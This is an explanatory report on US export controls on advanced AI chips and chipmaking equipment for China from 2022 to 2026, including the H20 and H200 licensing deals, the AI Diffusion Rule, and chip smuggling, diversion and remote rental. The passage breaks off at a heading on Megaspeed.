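A Chinese company that designs its own AI chip and has it made in China still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security began to control this memory as a separate product with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

The class for HBM, 3A090.c, covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB a second per square millimetre of its area. A stack of HBM3, the kind in the H100, delivers 819 GB a second from about 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 GB a second per square millimetre. The figure for a typical gaming card's memory chip is about 0.4, so the limit is unlikely to cover ordinary memory, such as that in laptops, by accident.

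BIS does not apply this test to memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor. An H100 contains several stacks of HBM, but the exporter classifies the whole product by its TPP. BIS aims the control mainly at Chinese chips such as Huawei's. Because SK Hynix and Samsung use American technology, the foreign direct product rule lets BIS apply the control to them as well as to Micron.

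### Chips of unknown speed

A foundry knows which process it used to make a chip, but not always how fast the finished product will be. It may have no right to examine the customer's design, and another company may later package several pieces of silicon into one much faster product. In October 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned out to match one inside a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

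BIS had already told foundries to be suspicious of designs with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But it found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the 3A090 thresholds, and that a customer could order a chip just under the transistor limit. In January 2025 it therefore reversed the burden of proof with the foundry due diligence rule. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer, BIS now presumes that it is a 3A090.a chip for data centres. The presumption also covers chips made for phones, cars and network equipment.

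The rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is one that BIS trusts. BIS named 33 approved designers at the start, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. It also accepted designers from Taiwan and many allied countries if they had no Chinese parent and let the foundry report on them.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other D:5 countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
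- One of 24 approved packaging companies does the packaging and gives the same assurance.

For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

BIS chose transistors because a foundry can estimate their number without trusting the customer. The foundry multiplies the chip's area by the most transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. If the process fits 140 million, the estimate is 14 billion for a phone processor of 100 square millimetres, which is well under the limit, and 114 billion for a chip the size of the H100. The H100 actually has 80 billion, so the method overestimates, but that error can't let through a chip that is over the limit.

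A Chinese company could still get around the rule by setting up a designer in Southeast Asia, keeping each chip just below the transistor limit and ordering it from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea. In November 2026 BIS withdrew both transistor-count routes from designers in certain countries, and from designers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The South Korean trade reporter 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, lists these countries as those in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia, plus the five that BIS had just added to its licence list. These designers can now use only the route for trusted designers.

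A small company in Singapore that designs a network chip must now get BIS's approval, or its foundry must treat the chip as a restricted AI processor. Under the January 2025 rule, a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent cannot join the approved list, so its foundry seems to have to apply for a licence, even for a car chip. Some of the burden will fall on South Korea. Small designers were the main users of the transistor-count routes, according to 이, and six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, including Samsung.

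## How did the US restrictions develop from 2022 to 2025?

Before 2022, the United States mostly restricted chip sales to particular Chinese organisations. It put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and in 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Chinese internet companies could still buy Nvidia's best data-centre GPU.

### The letters of August 2022

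On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell certain chips to China or Russia, according to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*. The requirement covered the A100, the forthcoming H100 and any later Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and link speed. AMD received a similar order for its top AI chip, the MI250, but could keep selling the older MI100.

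BIS did this with an "is informed" letter, which tells a company directly that particular exports need a licence. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022) traces Nvidia's letter to a section of the regulations on military end users. BIS rarely uses such letters. They are quick to issue because BIS doesn't have to publish a rule, but each one binds only the company that receives it.

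The chipmakers made the letters public. McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, reported that Nvidia expected to lose up to $400 million in sales and that its shares fell 6.5% in after-hours trading.

The letters applied to every customer in China, although officials gave a military reason for them. A Commerce Department spokesperson cited "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. If companies pass on what they buy to the military, officials cannot safely treat any Chinese buyer as purely civilian.

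### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks later Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a broader reason. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also argued that the sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could hurt an adversary and wear down its capabilities over time.

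Under a sliding scale, officials would allow sales of a chip once American companies had one a couple of generations better, so the limit would rise every few years. To keep the largest possible lead, they would instead leave the limit where it was while American chips improved, and BIS has mostly done this. It based its 2022 limit on the A100, a chip from 2020, and the main performance threshold for AI chips is still a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP more than seven times as high.

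The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its first general rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. In its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials said that China used such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. One official also mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. At a briefing six days later, BIS linked the rule to Sullivan's speech, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022).

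The controls therefore had two aims from the start, and these could require different rules. If the United States only wanted to keep chips from the Chinese army, it could in principle let a Shanghai hospital buy H100s, as long as it could check where the chips went. But if it wants the largest possible lead in AI, every H100 sold to China matters, whoever buys it.

### Chip-making equipment

If the United States had restricted only finished chips, China could have bought the machines to make its own. The October 2022 rule therefore also required a licence for goods going to Chinese factories that made any of the following:

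- logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer
- working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch, a measure of how closely the circuits are packed, of 18 nanometres or less
- flash memory with at least 128 layers.

BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for Chinese-owned factories and reviewed those for foreign-owned factories, such as Samsung's and SK Hynix's, case by case. From 12 October, American engineers also needed a licence to help these factories develop or make advanced chips.

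The United States had consulted its allies but acted before they had matching rules. Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important chipmaking machines. If they had kept selling to China, American toolmakers would have lost business and China would still have got much of what it needed. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions in 2023.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

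BIS revised the rules in October 2023, mainly because companies had found ways around them. It changed the criteria for restricted chips to cover Nvidia's A800 and H800, restricted more types of chipmaking equipment, and extended the licence requirement for chips to 40 more countries, according to Mayer Brown's *BIS Expands October 2022 Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing*. BIS intended to approve most sales to those countries, so the requirement was largely a way to see who was buying.

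In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the controls kept a "clear focus on military applications". BIS also asked the public about the risks of companies renting out chips over a network, a gap in the controls that it did not act on until November 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the next large package on 2 December 2024. Its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) says the package was meant to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair its development of its own semiconductor industry. The second objective had been implicit in the equipment controls since 2022. BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of equipment and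 three types of software, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, most of them in China.

BIS also claimed authority over certain foreign-made machines bound for China if they contained any American chips, but it left room for allies to regulate their own companies. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), for one class of equipment going to certain listed factories, BIS applied US law to exports from close partners only if their governments had no equivalent controls.

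A Chinese chipmaker could also order a machine for an older factory and then move it to an advanced one next door. To prevent this, BIS told suppliers to treat physically connected buildings as a single factory unless it advised otherwise.

China responded to the 2022 rule by filing a complaint with the World Trade Organization, and in 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. After the December 2024 package, it announced a ban in principle on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which gave it leverage similar to that of the United States over AI chips.

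### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier rules were meant to keep chips out of China and a few other countries. The administration now also tried to influence where the rest of the world built its largest AI data centres. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries.

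The rule divided foreign countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Limit on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners | Germany, Japan, Taiwan, United Kingdom | None for companies based in these countries |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Saudi Arabia | About 50,000 advanced GPUs per country for 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with the United States |
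| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | China, Iran, Russia | Presumption of denial |

BIS set the middle limit at a total TPP of 790 million, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals about 50,000 H100s, half the number in the earlier example of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run.

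Middle-tier countries could get more chips in other ways. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the national limit. The White House expected most orders to be this small. A data-centre company that met strict security standards could get up to 320,000 GPUs over two years.

American cloud companies could apply for a worldwide authorisation. Those that received it would have to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and the 18 partners combined. They could put no more than 7% in any other single country. A company with a million H100s could have installed up to 70,000 in India.

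The rule also included the first US export controls on model weights, the parameters that training produces. A country that copied an advanced model's weights could run the model without buying the chips needed to train it. BIS required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It exempted models whose weights were already public, as well as closed models less powerful than the best public ones.

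Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American companies abroad. The European Commission also objected, because only ten of the 27 EU members were among the 18 partners. An exporter could have sold without limit to a German company in Berlin, while sales to a Polish company in Warsaw would have counted towards a national limit, even though Germany and Poland belong to the EU's single market.

Critics also warned that middle-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. This was not a strong objection in the short term. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and deliver most or all of them within China. The objection would be stronger if Huawei could make enough chips to export many of them.

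On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. But it did not relax every control. BIS issued guidance the same day on preventing diversion, the use of AI chips to train models, and the legal risks of using advanced Chinese chips, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

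Engadget reported in *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* that a replacement might become part of tariff negotiations. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day the rescission was announced, and Nvidia announced a large sale to a Saudi state-backed company. Without fixed national limits, the administration could negotiate over chips with each government separately.

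The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including the national limits and the control on model weights.

### The H20

The administration changed its policy on Nvidia's H20 three times in 2025. In April it imposed a licence requirement, citing the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chip in a supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 chips and purchase commitments.

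In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to a trade deal over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. He also argued that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He wanted to protect the American lead by selling chips that were well behind the best, which was close to the opposite of Sullivan's policy of protecting it by withholding chips.

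In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's equivalent, the MI308, in China in exchange for permission to sell them there. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. Nvidia had earlier estimated that it was losing about $8 billion of H20 sales in one quarter. The government's share of that would have been about $1.2 billion.

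Lawyers doubted that the government could take this money. The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and the Export Control Reform Act bars fees in connection with licence applications. The government could answer the constitutional objection by arguing that the companies had agreed to pay, or that a chip shipped from Taiwan to China is not exported from an American state. The objection under the Act seems harder to answer, because the companies agreed to pay in order to get licences. But Nvidia and AMD had little reason to sue over a deal that reopened a market to them, and anyone else might have had trouble showing a court that the payment harmed them.

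In late August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation requiring the payment. The arrangement is also hard to justify on security grounds, because giving the US government 15% of the price does not make a chip less useful to an army. Trump nevertheless took the same approach to the much faster H200 that December, asking for 25%.

### The affiliates rule

On 30 September 2025, BIS published the affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Stakes held by different listed owners counted together, so the rule would cover a business owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another.

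China responded on 9 October with broad controls on rare earths. It claimed authority over some foreign-made products that contained small amounts of Chinese material, much as the United States does with foreign-made chips. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and each side agreed to suspend its new controls for a year.

In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would continue to evaluate US interests during the suspension, but it did not claim that the affiliates had become less of a risk. It estimated that exporters would submit only 245 fewer licence applications over the year. That figure probably understates the suspended rule's burden on exporters, because they would have had to investigate the owners of many customers and might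 have dropped some rather than apply.

The restrictions were due to return on 10 November 2026. A few days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) postponed them again, but only until 10 January 2027, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce.

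China made matching two-month extensions. It continued to suspend its ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It also continued to suspend trade and investment bans on certain American companies, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry attributed both decisions to the latest round of trade talks.

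The truce has not stopped every new American restriction. Later in November 2026, BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led trade talks with China, so the Treasury is now involved in both the negotiations and the controls.

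## Should the US sell older AI chips to China, and what has been delivered?

In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the money from the sales. The H200 was about a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, but its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times that of the H20. Eight months earlier, the administration had treated the H20 as too risky to sell freely. Since the December announcement, the United States has approved the sale of far more chips than China has let in.

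### The conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into its regulations on 15 January 2026. Officials now review exports from the United States to China case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

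The exporter has to meet several conditions. The first is that, for each product, the total TPP sent to China and Macau can be at most 50% of the total shipped to American customers since the product's launch. Every H200 has the same TPP, so if Nvidia had sold a million in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip designed only for China, like the H20, would have no American sales and therefore no allowance. The rule sets no limit on all models combined.

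The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from chips meant for American users. This is hard to promise while high-bandwidth memory, which every H200 needs, is scarce.

Before each shipment is exported, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample of the chips there. The test can show that the chips are no faster than the exporter declared, but not who will use them.

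BIS relies on exporters to check their customers. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use and that no company on the Entity List will receive them or use them remotely. It must also describe the customer's physical security and procedures for screening users, and list any intended cloud users from China, Russia and six other countries.

If the customer rents out computing power, it must promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and has published many of its models. Read literally, this promise would stop it from publishing any model trained on licensed H200s, since anyone could download it. BIS says it will routinely check what exporters certify, but the rule doesn't require anyone to inspect the Chinese data centre after delivery.

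### How the government collects 25%

The January rule doesn't mention the 25%. The government collects it as a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia has to bring the chips there from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, pay the tariff, have them tested and send them back across the Pacific to China.

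Routing the chips through the US avoids the constitutional objection to the 15% payment on the H20, because the government can tax imports. An opponent could still argue that a tariff on chips that are only passing through is effectively an export tax.

The tariff raises little money by a government's standards. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If customs officials valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff came to about $600 million.

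### What the US approved and what arrived

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released some licensing records, which are normally confidential (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026).

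The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, and most of the named buyers are large internet companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. Alibaba could buy 75,000 from Nvidia, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. Some of these companies are on a US Defense Department list of alleged Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr notes that the department added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences.

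The BIS tables are dated 11 May and marked "Approved, not shipped". Two months later, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he also called the quantity sent to mainland China and Hong Kong "trivial".

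ByteDance and Tencent received their first Nvidia H200 chips in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China granted import licences case by case and required each company to keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside the mainland.

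By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Both figures come from anonymous sources.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Sales to China requested from BIS (Nvidia and AMD) | 3.4 million |
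| Approved by BIS, December 2025 to May 2026 (Nvidia and AMD) | 879,868 |
| H200s that Beijing might admit, according to a July 2026 report | Fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s received by each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 |

The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in sales in Nvidia's accounts. At $34,000 each, the H100's release price, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips. For 600,000 chips, the price would be $4,000 each, which is far too low. Sales in earlier quarters can't explain the difference if Kessler was right that exports were trivial in mid-July. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold to China, perhaps because intermediaries in other countries bought them, or the sources may have overestimated the stock. The sales figure is more reliable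 because Nvidia has to answer to investors for it. It suggests that Chinese companies had bought tens of thousands of licensed H200s by late October, not hundreds of thousands.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before, and BIS had issued its remote-access rule on 16 November, but Beijing's import limits alone could explain the decision. No comparable figures are public for AMD's deliveries.

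### Why Beijing held the chips back

China has left AI chips in a warehouse despite being short of them because its government's main concern is dependence on American technology. It had already shown this concern in 2025, when regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. The United States had blocked the H20 and then allowed it again within about three months, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that any data centre built on American chips might lose its supply at short notice.

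Beijing also wants to keep a market for Chinese chipmakers. In July 2026, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report in The Information that AsiaOne cites. The officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors for inference where possible. This is a sensible way to ration foreign chips, because slower chips and immature software are a bigger handicap in training than in inference. The policy gives Chinese chipmakers income from inference while they try to catch up in training.

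Chinese internet companies would buy more if they could. In late October, sellers on the unofficial market in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

### The case for selling

Huang has argued for years that the United States should sell to China. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that in December, after his resignation, he told senators that China should have access to earlier generations of American chips so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure.

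Supporters of sales argue that if Chinese developers can't get Nvidia's chips, they will have to rewrite and retest much of the code they built on Nvidia's CUDA platform so that it runs on other companies' chips. That software makes Huawei's chips more useful to everyone else, including customers outside China. Supporters also argue that Nvidia can spend its Chinese revenue on research, which helps American companies stay ahead.

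Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. But these orders also weaken the case for selling the H200, because if Chinese companies will buy millions of slower Nvidia cards, they can stay with CUDA without the H200.

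The larger problem is that the Chinese government can overrule the developers. Selling H200s can keep Chinese companies on American technology only if their government lets them buy enough to rely on. So far it has allowed in only small numbers and reserved as much inference as possible for Chinese chips.

The revenue argument is weaker still. The $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China was about 2% of its data-centre revenue in the same quarter. If it had sold all 879,868 approved chips itself at $34,000 each, it would have earned about $30 billion, less than a third of that quarter's data-centre revenue. That revenue had more than doubled in a year almost entirely without licensed sales to China, so Nvidia's research budget doesn't seem to depend on them.

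### The case against selling

Opponents in Congress want to keep computing power from Chinese AI companies because they think it is what those companies lack most. They argue that China has plenty of engineers and electricity but can't make enough good chips. Unofficial prices support this argument, since buyers wouldn't pay three times last year's price for an older chip if Chinese factories could supply enough good substitutes.

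The approved sales would have added more than 40% to China's stock of AI computing power, which was about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. They also equal more than a year and a half of Huawei's output at its late-2025 rate. Huawei's production has probably grown since, but the sales would still have been a major addition.

With the 75,000 H200s that BIS approved for it, Alibaba alone could complete the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run from the earlier example in about 39 days, if it could put them all in one cluster. With the 10,000 that several companies actually received, the same run would take more than nine months.

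China's chip shortage is so severe that its own manufacturers can probably sell nearly everything they make, so most H200s would add to China's total instead of replacing Chinese chips. This weakens the reply supporters could make that American imports relieve the shortage at the expense of Chinese chipmakers.

Some critics object to negotiating over export controls as well as to selling the chips. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in July that Trump had turned export controls into a "bargaining chip" with China. He pointed out that the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to its export control list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kessler answered that it was important to enforce the existing list.

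Based on deliveries so far, the harm opponents feared has mostly not happened yet, mainly because Beijing kept the chips out. If Chinese companies had bought 70,000 licensed H200s by late October, that would have added about 3.5% to China's late-2025 stock. None of the American conditions would have held deliveries to that level, and BIS had approved more than ten times as many chips.

If the Hong Kong stock is as large as reported, Beijing could also quickly add to the mainland's computing power by letting the chips in. The 600,000 H200s would have about four-fifths of the computing power that Meta's Prometheus site had in May 2026. Running and cooling them would take over 800 MW. Tom's Hardware says Hong Kong can't power the chips that companies have to keep there, which may be one reason they are still in storage. Power would be less of a problem on the mainland, and the United States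 can no longer stop these chips at its own border.

On the evidence so far, opponents of the sales have the better argument. The chips are clearly valuable to Chinese developers, while the benefits to the United States are either small or depend on Beijing's cooperation. The main uncertainty is whether years of scarcity would push China to build a chip industry that can export in volume. If so, restricting sales could end up hurting the United States, and a year of small deliveries can't rule that out.

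### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the GAIN AI Act

Congress is close to passing a law on chip sales to China that would leave the H200 policy in place. The AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored in the Senate by Republican Jim Banks, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). BIS could still approve H200 sales case by case.

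BIS already presumes denial for Blackwell chips, so the immediate effect on sales would be small. But the administration could no longer change the policy on its own, as it did for the H20 and the H200.

Banks got the bill included in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July 2026. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), although it was restricting chip imports itself at the time. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the provisions, according to Mills (2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

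The lobbying failed to keep them out of the final draft. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the act in the defence bill, along with two others on chip smuggling and chipmaking equipment. Negotiators released the text on 8 December. According to Techkoll, the House Rules Committee was due to consider it the next day, with final votes in both chambers to follow. As of 9 December the bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

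The GAIN AI Act would require chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate put it in its defence bill in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final text that December. The text of this year's defence bill includes three chip-export bills but not the GAIN AI Act, so it is unlikely to become law in 2026. The January rule has a weaker requirement, that exporters certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. BIS wrote that condition and can remove it without asking Congress.

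## How do US chips still reach Chinese users, and what has been done about it?

A Chinese company that wants Nvidia's chips without a licence can buy smuggled ones, have a foreign subsidiary buy them, or rent them in a data centre outside China. Smuggling has been illegal since the controls began. Purchases by subsidiaries have needed a licence since November 2023, although for about a year many exporters were unsure whether BIS still enforced this. BIS treated renting as outside its rules from 2009 until November 2026.

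### Diversion

Diversion is the movement of a lawfully exported chip to a buyer or country that the licence or the rules don't allow. Typically, a company outside China orders servers and says it will use them locally, and middlemen then send them on to China. The manufacturer may not know, since the sale looked legitimate.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the think tank Center for a New American Security, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the estimate relies on indirect evidence such as press investigations of smuggling networks. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would equal about 7% of the AI computing power that China had at the end of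 2025. The median is also twice the number of licensed H200s, about 70,000, that Chinese companies seem to have bought by late October 2026.

Criminal cases provide firmer evidence, but only about the smugglers who were caught. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $34,000 each, that would be about 4,700 chips. The department announced the case on the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

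A larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They did not charge Supermicro. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of the scheme, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. If each chip cost $40,000 including its share of the server, $510 million would pay for about 13,000 chips. So if the allegation is true, the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range is probably too low, at least for 2025.

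Other governments don't necessarily enforce US export law. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers worth about $390 million that had gone to Malaysia, but the charge was fraud, for allegedly lying to the suppliers about where the servers would end up. Malaysia opened its own inquiry.

Prices in China suggest that enforcement has made smuggling harder without stopping it. In October 2026, the unofficial price of an eight-H200 server was more than $110,000 per chip, over three times the H100's release price, so the chips were clearly hard to get. But sellers were also offering servers with Blackwell chips. BIS presumes denial of export license applications for these chips, so any that the sellers really had in stock had probably been diverted. High prices also make smuggling more profitable.

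BIS has few people to check where chips go. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald and Fist. Congress gave the whole agency about $191 million for 2024 and $235 million for 2026. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in the 2026 amount about every five hours. The agency's budget also has to pay for licensing and controls on everything else BIS regulates.

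### Foreign subsidiaries

The ownership test of November 2023 is meant to stop a Chinese internet company from openly filling its own data centre in Malaysia or France with Nvidia's best chips. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS moved the test for the fastest chips into the same part of the regulations as the rule's worldwide licence requirement. The Trump administration then decided not to enforce that requirement. Because the two were together, exporters came to doubt whether the test still applied.

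BIS answered on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It reasoned that the ownership test was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had not affected the test. Exporters had therefore needed a licence for these sales throughout.

In the guidance, BIS said that "until further notice" genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using, storing or servicing chips already in place. For example, a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia that had installed 1,000 H100s in late 2025 could keep running them, even if the exporter should have applied for a licence.

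The test also doesn't cover a buyer's customers, only its owners. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could therefore buy the same 1,000 H100s and rent them all to a Chinese company.

### Renting chips abroad

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS similarly reasoned that nothing was exported if a foreign customer used a program on an American server but could not download it. In 2009 few people expected that renting computers would become a way to build technology of military importance.

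In 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training an AI model, and used about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. If each server held eight H100s, the engineers had the use of about 2,400. BIS would almost certainly have refused a licence to ship those chips to China.

There is a reasonable case for letting Chinese companies rent US chips located outside China. The Chinese government can't seize the chips there, and the operator can cut off a customer at any time. American companies also earn money from the hardware. If Chinese companies would otherwise rent from operators who use Huawei's chips, a ban would lose the United States both that income and the ability to cut them off.

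For training, though, where the chips are matters very little, because the customer can take the finished model home. The weights of a model with 1 trillion 16-bit parameters take up 2,000 GB. The customer could copy them to China in less than half an hour over a connection that carries 10 gigabits (1.25 GB) a second. Cutting off access to the chips after that would not take the model away. Losing access is a more serious threat to a company that rents chips for inference, since it needs them every day.

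### Megaspeed

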